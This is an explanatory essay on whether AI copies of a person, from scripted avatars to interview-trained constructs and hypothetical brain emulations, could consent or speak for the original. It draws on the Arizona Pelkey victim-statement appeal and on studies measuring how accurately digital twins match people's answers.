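# Can a simulated copy of a person consent for the original, and can its word be checked?

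## What it takes to speak for someone else

A simulated copy of a person is a program that answers, acts or thinks as that person would, with varying accuracy. Whether the copy could consent for the original, the person it imitates, is a question for medical ethics, the philosophy of personal identity and the law on acting for others. An invented case raises most of the issues. On Monday a hospital scans Ann's brain and starts a program that reproduces the way it works. On Friday Ann is unconscious, and her doctors ask the copy whether to perform a risky operation on her.

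### Consent

Consent is an act by which someone with the right to decide permits what would otherwise wrong them. Surgery that would be treatment with the patient's permission is assault without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes consent as A consenting to B's doing something to A, under a certain description of what B will do. A is both the person who consents and the person acted on, but in Ann's case it is in doubt whether these are the same person.

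On the usual account in bioethics, consent is valid when the person has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information and decides voluntarily. Each of these conditions fails fairly often. A man still groggy from an anaesthetic signs a form that he couldn't explain a minute later. A doctor describes a grim prognosis in obscure Latin, and the patient nods without understanding. A woman offers a kidney because her family has threatened her. The person must also have standing, which is the right to decide the matter at all. Medical cases tend to hide this condition because a patient normally meets it just by being the patient. If your neighbour tells builders they may knock down your garden wall, his consent is invalid because the wall is yours, even if he is clear-headed, well informed and under no pressure.

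Many Western legal systems presume that adults are capable of making their own medical decisions, according to *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2020). In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes the same presumption and adds that an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone is unable to decide. Both presumptions are about persons, and whether they could extend to a program is an open question.

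Refusing treatment also often requires less than consenting to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that a patient's refusal often stands even when she lacks the capacity or the information to authorise the treatment, and that a change of mind overrides any number of earlier agreements. This rule protects the person whose body it is, so it covers a copy's refusal only if the copy is that person or has some other claim to speak for her.

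Doctors sometimes operate on unconscious patients whose wishes nobody can discover in time, and they often justify it by "presumed consent". Critics call this a fiction, since the patient never consented. A more defensible reading is that the patient presumably would have consented had she been able to. A copy might supply very good evidence of what the original would have done, but the original would still not have consented.

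### Four roles

The copy's "yes" could enter Ann's hospital room in four different roles, and each needs something different in order to work.

The most ambitious claim is that the copy speaks *as the person*. On this view, the copy is Ann, so its word is her consent, and nobody has to appoint it, just as a patient doesn't have to appoint herself. This works only if Ann and the copy are one and the same person. If they are, the usual conditions for consent apply to the copy, so someone has to explain the operation to it and nobody may threaten it.

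A *delegate* is someone whom a person has authorised to decide in their name. The delegate can be someone else entirely, such as a brother or a solicitor. To act as Ann's delegate, the copy needs an authorisation that she gave while she was able to, that covers this kind of decision and that she has not withdrawn. Software engineers have also run into the difference between these two roles. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), AI agents often impersonate the people they work for, so an outside service cannot tell whether it is dealing with the user or the program. The paper proposes a credential that identifies both the user who delegated and the agent who acts. Similarly, a copy that signs "Ann" makes a different claim from one that signs "for Ann, by her copy", even if the rest of the message is identical.

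*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites the rule in agency law that a delegate who goes beyond what the principal authorised violates the relationship between them. In *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues argue that delegated authority should be limited to a purpose, open to inspection and revocable. In their example, a software double drafts emails for Maya, an imaginary designer, and they hold that it should not start accepting contracts in her name without separate authorisation.

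The law may also restrict who can be a delegate. In England and Wales, an adult can sign a lasting power of attorney, a document naming someone to make decisions for her. *Persons who lack capacity*, Part 1 of the 2005 Act, requires the person named to be an individual who has reached 18, except that a trust corporation can be named if the power covers only property and affairs. Under the Act, an instrument that breaks the rules "confers no authority". Even under a valid one, the delegate must act in the patient's best interests and follow any restrictions she wrote in. If Ann had named her copy in such a document before the scan, it would be hard to show that a program that started running on Monday was an individual, and harder still to show that it had reached 18.

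A *surrogate* decides for a person who cannot, and usually that person did not choose them for the decision. A law or custom gives the surrogate authority because somebody has to decide. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* takes a generous view of the role from the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock, in which the surrogate carries the patient's own authority into a situation she cannot handle herself, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. English law is more cautious. Whoever decides for someone without capacity must act in her best interests, and her past wishes are one factor in judging what those are. Substituted judgment, the rule that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, makes those wishes central. The copy would succeed as a surrogate if some rule admitted it to the role and it then decided by the standard that rule sets, even if it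 was not Ann and she had not chosen it.

Last, the copy could be a *witness*, who reports what a person wants but has no power to decide for them. English law already makes room for human witnesses. Where practicable, the decision-maker must take into account the views of the patient's carers and of anyone the patient named to be consulted. A witness has to be accurate and honest. This is the most limited role a copy could have, and it looks like the easiest to justify, because doctors who doubt the report can discount it.

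People are already trying out something between these roles. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes workshops in which participants trained a system called ACPAgent to be their own proxy in advance care planning, the practice of settling beforehand what treatment one would want. Forty per cent of the participants could not identify another person they trusted. The workshops were small, so the percentage means little, but it suggests that demand might come from people with nobody to name, for whom the alternative to a copy is a stranger. The same software could serve as a delegate, if doctors must follow its answer, or as a witness, if they may merely consult it.

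### Three kinds of copy

Which role a copy can fill depends partly on what it is made of.

An *avatar* is a likeness with a person's face and voice that speaks words written by someone else. Making one requires pictures, recordings and a script, and is no longer hard. The likeness doesn't show what the person wants, so an avatar's "yes" should carry the same weight as a "yes" from the scriptwriter.

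A *construct* is a model built from a person's recorded words and behaviour. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* says such systems can reproduce aspects of a person's psychology, values and style of communication, depending on how their makers train them, and lists medical decision-making among the proposed uses. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* gives an existing example, LuFlot, a conversational program that is trained on the writings of the philosopher Luciano Floridi and that his students can question and argue with.

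A construct is a digital twin when the original is alive and the construct serves to predict that person or act in their name. The data used to build it can be very intimate. Besides Maya, Bonagiri and colleagues imagine Diego, a patient whose clinic models him using therapy transcripts, prescription history, sleep data from a wearable device and records of his calls to a crisis line. The clinic uses the model to *simulate* Diego, trying treatments on it before trying them on him, whereas Maya's double *acts as* Maya. Bonagiri and colleagues describe any such system as a representation of a person, not the person, which would rule out the most ambitious of the four roles for every construct, however good its predictions.

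An *emulation*, or upload, is a hypothetical program that reproduces the working of one particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Ann's copy is one of these. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation can match its target's outputs by any method, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation would find the memory, or report that there isn't one.

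Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, the largest piece of human brain that researchers had mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, was about one cubic millimetre. It contained roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons. The method also destroys the brain, which technicians fix chemically after death, slice and photograph. Ann's case assumes a whole-brain scan that the patient survives, which no one knows how to perform.

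The claims that sound closest to emulation concern fruit flies. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body and obtained several behaviours from it. The brain model rests on a 2024 study by Philip Shiu and others. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the study gave every neuron identical settings and calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count in the wiring map by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. The map doesn't record how strong each synapse is, how long it delays a signal or how the individual neurons respond. Mineault concluded in September 2026 that "we have not uploaded flies", and "emulation" does seem too strong a word for a model that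 relies on so much guesswork. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which is about as optimistic as informed writing on the subject gets, predicts a human brain running on a computer in the next few decades but rules out the next few years.

### The same person, and what she really wants

A copy can be *qualitatively* identical to the original, meaning exactly like it, without being *numerically* identical, meaning one and the same thing. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, illustrates the difference with his father's fax machine. As a child, he was puzzled that the sheet of paper was still there after it had been sent. The machine had transmitted the information on the page, and a second page came out at the other end. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if other copies exist, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the reproductions. Goldwater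 argues that uploading could preserve a person only if persons are like novels, and that most theories of personal identity treat them as more like paintings. In the Ann case there is a further difficulty, because the original is still in the bed. The Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses a patient, C, whose case ends with two and then three conscious minds, and concludes that these may be qualitatively similar to C's original consciousness without being numerically identical to C. Qualitative likeness can be enough for a copy to act as a witness, but a copy must be numerically identical to the person to speak as them.

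Ann's *considered will* is what she wants after informed and unpressured reflection, which can differ a good deal from a passing wish. At a hospital bedside, for example, she might refuse an operation out of fright and want it a few hours later. Consent can be valid without reflecting considered will. The law lets people make unwise decisions, so a patient who understands the risks and signs in a hurry has consented, even if she would have decided otherwise after a week's thought. Considered will is also not enough for consent. If Ann would favour the operation on reflection, that alone does not permit it, because she has not given permission. Philosophers of idealised preference disagree about how to define the reflection that counts. A copy's answer can therefore be faithful to how Ann would have reacted on the spot and still miss what she cared about.

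### The testimony problem

Suppose the copy says, "I'm Ann, and I want the operation." Those are two claims, and a copy may make both whether or not they are true.

One claim is about the original's wishes. A construct with no record of what Ann thought about surgery can still invent a fluent answer that sounds like her, just as the diary model invented a childhood. Listeners couldn't tell from the sound of the answer that it was invented, and Ann can't correct it on Friday. But someone could have measured the copy's accuracy while Ann was awake by asking both of them the same questions and counting how often their answers agreed. Diego can be compared with his model at any time. Bonagiri and colleagues ask whose account should guide his care if he says that involving his family would harm him and the model predicts otherwise. On consent, it seems clear enough that Diego's account should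 prevail, since only he can refuse. But the model might conceivably be better at predicting how he would fare.

The other claim, "I'm Ann", is about the copy itself, and it is harder to test. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, imagines asking his own upload. It will say that it is him, it will remember things that only he could remember, and it may feel like him from the inside, and it "might still be not me". Gäb gets there from a contested view of the self, as a bare point of view that is separate from memory and character. Someone who thinks that memory and character are all there is to a person will reject that view. The point about evidence survives without it. By Bayes' rule, hearing a statement changes the odds that it is true by this factor:

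(chance of hearing it if it is true) ÷ (chance of hearing it if it is false)

An accurate emulation of Ann would be equally likely to say "I'm Ann" whether it was Ann or a newly made being with her memories. The Bayes factor is therefore about 1, and the listener learns almost nothing about which it is. Making the copy more accurate does not help, because an accurate copy will say the same thing in either case.

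Four questions therefore apply to any copy that says "yes" for somebody:

1. Is it accurate? Would the original have given this answer, to this question, knowing these facts?
2. Is it authorised, whether by being the person, by her appointment or by a rule that lets it stand in? (A witness can do without.)
3. Is it free? Whoever runs a copy controls what it hears and whether it goes on running, which is more power than the family in the kidney case ever had.
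4. Whose will does it express: the original's passing wish, her considered will, the copy's own by now, or that of the people who built it?

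## The Pelkey video: a dead man's statement written by his sister

On 1 May 2025, a US criminal court heard an avatar of Christopher Pelkey address the man who had shot him. Pelkey had been dead for three and a half years, and his sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script. The avatar was the crudest kind of copy. *Family creates AI video to depict Arizona man addressing his killer* (Salgado and Goudsward, 2025) described the event as apparently one of the first of its kind in a US courtroom.

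The avatar didn't agree to anything on Pelkey's behalf, but it did seem to forgive his killer. Forgiveness is like consent in an important way, since on most accounts only the person who was wronged can give it. If you stole from a man who has since died, his sister may well be right when she tells you he would have forgiven you, but he still hasn't done so.

### The shooting and the video

On 13 November 2021, Pelkey and Gabriel Horcasitas stopped at a red light in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. According to ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona*, Pelkey, who was 37, got out of his truck and walked toward Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him. Pelkey was unarmed. Horcasitas claimed self-defence, and two juries heard the case. According to a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *Sestra nechala AI mluvit hlasem mrtvého bratra u soudu*, the first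 verdict was thrown out because the prosecution had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone that might have supported the defence. The second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

Before an American judge passes sentence, victims can tell the court how the crime has affected them in a victim impact statement. Arizona gives them a lot of freedom over its form. They can speak or submit something written or recorded, and the family's lawyers maintained that victims need not show the statement to anyone beforehand, as CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports.

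Wales found her own statement hard to write. She told FOX 10 Phoenix (*Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*) that she had her own views about how long Horcasitas should spend in prison, but believed her brother would have said something different. So she wrote a second statement for him. Her husband and a friend of his, who had made humanlike avatars at work, imitated Pelkey's voice from a video clip. They built the moving likeness from a single photograph, after removing his glasses and the logo on his hat and trimming his beard. Wales says that she wrote the words and that AI generated none of them. The software therefore supplied the face, voice and delivery, and had no information about what Pelkey thought.

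The night before the hearing, Wales told her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about the video. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) reports that Gattuso was hesitant until she watched it, then felt the court should see it. Prosecutors knew the family would speak but not what form the statement would take.

Nine or ten relatives and friends addressed the judge first (the reports differ). According to ABC15, Pelkey's brother also read out a statement that Pelkey himself had written. Then Wales played the video, which mixed real footage of her brother with the synthetic passages. The avatar introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas it was a shame they had met as they did, and in another life they could probably have been friends. It said it believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives, and added, "I always have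 and I still do."

The judge, Todd Lang, said that he "loved that AI" and felt it was genuine. He told the family that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas reflects the character I heard about today". PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reports that Lang also noted that the family had demanded the maximum sentence, yet had "allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". The words "as you saw it" show that he knew the view was the family's. But he then said that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", as though Pelkey himself could have asked for it.

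### The sentence

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence, according to Centrum.cz, for seven. The sentence appears to be the presumptive term, as ABC15 reported, which is the standard term that an Arizona judge can raise or lower. Several press reports called it the maximum, but Arizona law allows much longer terms for recklessly killing someone with a gun.

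The figures don't show that the video added eighteen months to Horcasitas's time in prison. He also received more than two years for endangerment, because one of his shots had hit another vehicle. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* points out that Lang made the two sentences concurrent, whereas the state had wanted them to be consecutive. In total, Horcasitas will serve less time than the prosecution requested. The video's message of forgiveness would also more naturally lead to a lighter sentence. Perhaps it did, and Lang would otherwise have given a longer one. Or perhaps the avatar made Pelkey so likeable that his death seemed a greater wrong. Lang never said from the bench how much weight he had given the video.

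### What the appeal court held

Horcasitas's lawyers filed a notice of appeal within hours, but the defense had not objected when the video played. Arizona courts review a complaint first raised on appeal only for *fundamental error*, which means the defendant must show both that the mistake was grave enough to undermine the fairness of the proceeding and that it harmed him.

On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, No. 1 CA-CR 25-0191, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals decided that he had shown both. The court affirmed the conviction, vacated the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*).

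The judges started from the rule that a victim's right to speak at sentencing does not override the defendant's right to due process. A sentencing judge may consider much that a jury at trial could not, but the information must still meet a minimum standard of reliability. The real footage of Pelkey met that standard, and the court said the family had been entitled to show it. The synthetic passages did not, because they were "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" but presented as the victim's own statements.

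The judges compared the video with photographs shown at sentencing in *State v. Rose*, a death-penalty case about the murder of a police officer. The photographs showed the officer's children at his graveside, and the court thought they came close to being unfairly prejudicial. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes the new ruling's conclusion that "the AI video crossed that line". The children really had stood at the grave, whereas the video "does not reflect actual events", as the judges put it, because Pelkey had never spoken to Horcasitas about forgiveness. The amount of emotion each produced can't explain the difference, since the photographs were at least as upsetting as anything the avatar said.

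Their main idea was that the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and what the judge heard as Pelkey's own voice. (Centrum.cz gives the phrase in Czech translation.) When a sister describes her brother, the listener knows he is hearing her interpretation. He can ask how well she knew her brother, whether grief makes her remember him as better than he was, and what she hopes to achieve. Wales still had to decide what her brother would say in the video, but the listener no longer sees her doing it.

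As for harm, the court admitted it couldn't determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence. But it held that Lang's own remarks proved he had relied on the video, and that this was enough to make the sentencing fundamentally unfair. That is a fairly generous reading of a test that puts the burden on the defendant, and may be the part of the ruling most open to attack. Lang spoke for about half an hour and, by Wales's count, mentioned the video once.

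### Why the label didn't help

The avatar announced in its first sentence that it was artificial, so nobody deceived the judge about the technology. Brown reports that, in the court's view, this disclosure did not cure the problem of attribution. The avatar said that it used "my picture and my voice profile" and that "I was able to be digitally regenerated to share with you today." These lines explain how the video was made but don't mention Stacey Wales, and the "I" is still supposed to be Pelkey. A viewer could therefore believe the disclaimer and still think that the opinions were Pelkey's.

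Kristen Reller, who represented Horcasitas on appeal, complained that the video never disclosed who wrote its words. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family answered that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work and was no different from any other video at a sentencing. Both claims about the credit could be true if it came from how Wales introduced the video, not from the video itself.

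A caption reading "words by Stacey Wales" would have corrected the disclaimer's omission, but it would do little about Reller's other objection, that a lifelike face and voice carry an emotional weight and an air of authenticity which the same words would lack if a relative read them aloud. Lang's reaction is some evidence for her view, though one judge's reaction to one video isn't much to generalise from. He was an experienced judge, had heard the disclaimer and said that the heart in question was Pelkey's as the family saw it, yet he still found the forgiveness "obvious".

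### The case for the sister

Wales deserves a better defence than some of the coverage gave her. She had known her brother all his life, and few people could have guessed better what he would say. She and her family wanted the maximum sentence, and someone inventing words to suit herself would have made him ask for it. Her script was forgiving, which is a reason to believe it. The prosecutors and Gattuso argued on appeal that the video represented Pelkey's character accurately, and the people who spoke before it was played seem to have described the same sort of man. The judge had also heard one text that Pelkey had written himself.

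Jason Lamm, who represented Horcasitas at the sentencing, pointed to evidence on the other side. He said numerous witnesses had testified that Pelkey's last words were a challenge to fight, shouted as he waved his arms in a crowded intersection. He compared the avatar to Pinocchio, with Geppetto supplying the voice. A generally forgiving man can still be furious at a traffic light, so Lamm's evidence doesn't refute the script, but it does show how much the script left out. No record from Pelkey's life could have settled what he felt about his own killing, because he had hardly any time to feel anything about it. The script's "I still do" is a claim about a state of mind that nobody had been able to ask him about since 2021.

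Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, offers a broader defence in an essay reposted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*. One recognised purpose of victim impact statements is to inform the sentencer, in particular by giving a glimpse of the life that the defendant ended. Cassell thinks an AI-generated statement builds on this and is not far removed from technologies that courts already accept. He is right about a good part of the video, because seeing Pelkey move and hearing something like his voice does tell a judge about him, although the real footage that the court allowed did this too. The argument is weaker for the script, because a glimpse of someone's life shows things that happened in it, and Pelkey's sister wrote the words.

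Wales compares avatars to photographs, which by her account took about fifteen years and five landmark cases to be accepted by American courts. Judges may get used to avatars too, but courts came to trust photographs because a photograph normally depends on what was in front of the lens. An avatar's speech depends on whoever wrote it, and better software won't change that. When asked about the complaint that the video was too emotional, Wales told KJZZ (*AI video of his victim played during trial*), "good. That was the point". That is a fair answer to the complaint about emotion, but it doesn't address the complaint that she wrote the words attributed to Pelkey.

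### The same words from her mouth

If the ruling stands, Wales intends to go back to Arizona and deliver the script again without the video. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." She says that reading it herself would be lawful, and on the court's reasoning she seems to be right. Whether the words are allowed would then depend on who speaks them, which is more than a technicality for at least three reasons.

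First, the claim changes with the speaker. When Wales says that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, she is stating a belief, and her presence is good evidence that she holds it. When the avatar says "I believe in forgiveness," the statement is presented as Pelkey's report about himself. If Wales has misjudged him, her own statement can still be sincere and well founded. The avatar's statement can't be defended that way, because Wales was the only person behind it who could be sincere.

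As a legal victim of the killing, Wales also has a right to address the court as herself, which the avatar lacks. The appeal docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026) lists an "S. W.", evidently Wales, as a crime victim. When she describes her brother's wishes, she is a witness, but the video made her report sound like his own statement.

The remaining reason is that the performance adds no evidence beyond the script. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lang had read the script on paper, with Wales's name at the top, and had raised his estimate that Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas from 60 per cent to 75. He then watches the avatar perform the same script. Wales would have had the avatar perform it the same way whether or not she was right about her brother, so the performance has a Bayes factor of 1 and the estimate should stay at 75. A familiar face and a warm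 voice encourage a further rise, which would be a mistake.

When Pelkey's brother read out Pelkey's own statement, nobody in the room could have been confused about whose words they were or who was speaking. The avatar did the reverse, using Pelkey's face and voice to deliver opinions his sister had written for him. CBS News mentions a New York litigant without a lawyer who had an avatar argue his case on video, until the judges noticed within seconds that the man on the screen did not exist. The face was false, but the case was the litigant's own and, unlike Pelkey, he was alive to answer for it.

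KJZZ reports that prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, which could restore the original sentence, so Wales may not have to read a statement for some time. If the court doesn't restore the sentence, the case goes back to Judge Lang, who loved the video.

### Recorded survivors and generated ones

Museums faced a version of this problem before the courts did. In Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, Holocaust survivors spent days in a studio answering many hundreds of questions on camera. A visitor asks a survivor's life-size image a question, and software searches for the recorded answer that fits it best. The exchange feels like a conversation, even when the survivor has since died.

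The software can choose badly, so a visitor who asks about liberation may get an answer about the journey to the camp. But the survivor still said those words, about his own life, knowing that strangers would hear them after his death. Anyone who doubts the answer can look for the original recording. A system that composed new sentences in the survivor's voice could handle many more questions, but he would never have said those sentences, and there would be no original recording to check. If asked about a guard the survivor never mentioned, it might make up a name and a face. Testimony is valuable because it comes from someone who was there, so even a correct answer from such a system would have little value as testimony. An invented detail would do harm, because Holocaust deniers could use it to cast doubt on the recordings as well.

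The Arizona court made the same distinction, between footage of Pelkey and sentences made up for him. Realism is a poor guide to which of the two something is. A flawless synthetic film of a survivor saying something new is not testimony, even if it looks better than a scratched tape of him that is.

### A draft federal rule

American evidence law is beginning to address machine-generated evidence, though not in a way that would have applied to the Pelkey video. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and invited comments until February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. A court could admit such output only if it met the Rule 702 standard for human experts, which requires that it help the court, rest on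 sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

The draft rule would not have applied to Wales's video. Arizona's courts have their own rules of evidence, and even in federal court most evidence rules do not govern sentencing. More importantly, the draft is about machines that reach conclusions, and this software only animated a photograph and read out what Wales had written. Testing its methods could not have shown whether she was right about her brother. If she had instead trained a language model on his messages and asked it what he would say to Horcasitas, the answer would have come from the model, and a court could reasonably have asked how often such a model's answers match what the person would have said.

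## Models built from interviews: how often they answer as the person would

Researchers have measured how often a construct's answers match the person's. The 85% figure that people usually quote comes from a careful study, but it doesn't mean that a construct gives the person's answer 85% of the time. Results were considerably worse in a later test with less familiar questions.

### How to build one

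Builders usually start with a general language model, which has no specific information about the person. The cheaper method is to put that information in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Someone pastes in an interview or a questionnaire, adds an instruction to answer as this person would, and asks the question. The model stays the same, so a different interview produces a construct of a different person.

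A prompt has limited room, so a builder with years of material needs a way to choose from it. Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the "Digital Me"*, describe a system that stores a profile of the person (interests, goals, major life events, notes on friends and how to talk to each of them) along with conversation logs and readings from wearable devices. For each reply, the software retrieves memories and passes them to the language model GPT-4o. It ranks them partly by a decay function that lowers a memory's priority over time. This is sensible for small talk, but it can bury old memories that still matter. If a woman promised her mother twenty years ago that she would never sell the family house, and has hardly mentioned it since, the software could easily leave out the promise, even though it might decide her answer to a buyer.

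The other method is to train the model further on the person's own words, which changes the model's weights. Coll and colleagues mention a social media influencer who in 2023 had a model trained on 2,000 hours of her content and charged fans by the minute to talk to it. Training can use far more material than a prompt can, and it picks up a manner of speaking well. But it blends the person's words with everything else the model has learned, so nobody can trace a given answer to a particular sentence the person wrote. If the person changes their mind, the old opinion is hard to remove, whereas you can delete a line from a prompt. Most people also leave far less than 2,000 hours of material, and what an influencer tells her fans may not be what she thinks.

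Whichever method the builder uses, the general model fills gaps in the person's record with what people in general, or people like that person, tend to say.

### Where the 85% comes from

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built constructs of 1,052 Americans by prompting. Each participant first talked for two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The script began by asking for the person's life story and went on to topics such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

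The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and filled in a standard personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Each construct took the same tests with one participant's full interview transcript in its prompt.

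The second sitting was there because people don't always agree with themselves, and it seems harsh to blame a model for missing an answer that the person herself wouldn't repeat. So the researchers divided one rate of agreement by the other:

normalised accuracy = (how often the model matches the person) ÷ (how often the person matches herself two weeks later)

On the survey this came to 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85.

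The construct therefore picked the person's answer on about 69 questions in a hundred. Reading the 85% as the chance that a given answer is right overstates the construct's accuracy by 16 points. A normalised score can also exceed 1. If someone answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten, more or less at random, two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always says "yes" will match her 90% of the time and score 1.10. Normalised accuracy is reasonable for comparing kinds of construct, but someone deciding whether to act on a construct's "yes" needs the raw figure.

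The table compares the normalised survey accuracy of models given different inputs, and these comparisons are more informative than the headline figure. Random choice would get 27% of answers right, and dividing that by the same 81.25% gives the figure for guessing.

| What the model received | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing, no model) | 0.33 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about herself | 0.70 |
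| Her age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.71 |
| Her answers to other questions in the study | 0.76 |
| A random fifth of her interview | 0.79 |
| A bullet-point summary of her interview | 0.83 |
| Her whole interview | 0.85 |

The interview clearly helped. The summary worked nearly as well as the full transcript, which suggests that the model relied more on what people said than on how they said it. But four facts that a stranger could find on a form were enough to score 0.71, so most of the score doesn't depend on anything the person said in the two-hour interview.

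The games bear more directly on consent than the survey does, because the participants' choices had consequences. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another who has no say. For the games, Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.66 after the same kind of normalising, against 0.80 for personality. A correlation is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. In average error, the interview gave no detectable advantage over the four demographic facts. The study's results are weaker for what people do with money than for what they say about themselves and their society.

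Consent also often requires more than one answer. Suppose a firm wants to use Ann's likeness and sends her a form with ten boxes, covering matters such as her voice, her photographs, advertising and use after her death. If a construct really had an 85% chance of ticking each box as Ann would, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole form right with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. At the raw 69%, the chance is about 2%. Real errors tend to cluster, since a construct that misjudges Ann's attitude to advertising will get several boxes wrong together, so a perfect form is somewhat more likely than these figures suggest. Ann herself, at 81%, would repeat all ten of her answers only about one time in eight, though her second form would be as valid as her first.

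### The same people, new questions

Language models have probably seen the General Social Survey in training, along with a lot of writing about how Americans answer it. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested less familiar material in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The topics ranged from whether someone would share a particular article to what they thought of hiring by algorithm, and many of the questions were new. Each of the 1,784 participants already had a digital twin, which was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

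The researchers measured accuracy with a score that gives credit for near misses. They divided the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629 on average. The twins, which were given 500 of the person's answers, averaged 0.748, only 0.014 more than the same model with no information about the person. With 14 demographic facts, the model scored 0.746, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full twin's score.

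They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic facts alone and 0.08 for no information. So the twins captured some differences between individuals, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But it was weak, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence, by the paper's comparison.

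Peng and colleagues report that Toubia and colleagues, who assembled the original data, had found an accuracy of 72% for these twins, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. The twins were at least as accurate in the larger study, but they looked less impressive because it also included a model that knew nothing about the person, and that model did almost as well.

### Right on average, wrong about her

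Suppose a hospital asks a hundred people whether it may use their old records for research, and ninety agree. A construct that answers "yes" for everybody is right 90% of the time but wrong about all ten people who refuse. Its correlation with the real answers is effectively zero, because its answer never varies. The average score hides this pattern of errors, which is about the worst possible for consent, since the point of asking is to find the people who say no.

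The way researchers calculate a correlation can also hide whether a model captures what is particular to a person. Park and colleagues took one person at a time and compared her answers with the construct's across many questions. Nearly everybody agrees more strongly that they are reliable workers than that they are cold to their friends, so a model given no information about someone can still predict fairly well which of her answers will be higher or lower. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across people, which removes that advantage and leaves only what distinguishes one person from another. This partly explains why the two papers' correlations are so far apart.

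Constructs can also rank people correctly and still misjudge each of them. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only the demographic facts predicts 3 for both, while the full twins predict 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but the twins put the two people in the right order. That might help a marketer decide whom to approach first. But to act on someone's consent, you need to know whether she would agree, not just whether she is more reluctant than her neighbour.

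Park and colleagues' five experiments show the same pattern in groups. The human participants reproduced four of the five effects, and the constructs reproduced only the same four. Effect sizes among people and constructs correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.93 for models given only demographic facts. Yet in an experiment on power and trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among constructs. The correlation could still be high because one of the five effects was much larger than the rest in both groups.

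### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues went on to look at how the twins went wrong, and found five patterns.

The researchers call the most basic problem insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than the people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of their originals. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means answers at opposite ends, the average gap was 0.175 between twin and model and 0.252 between twin and original.

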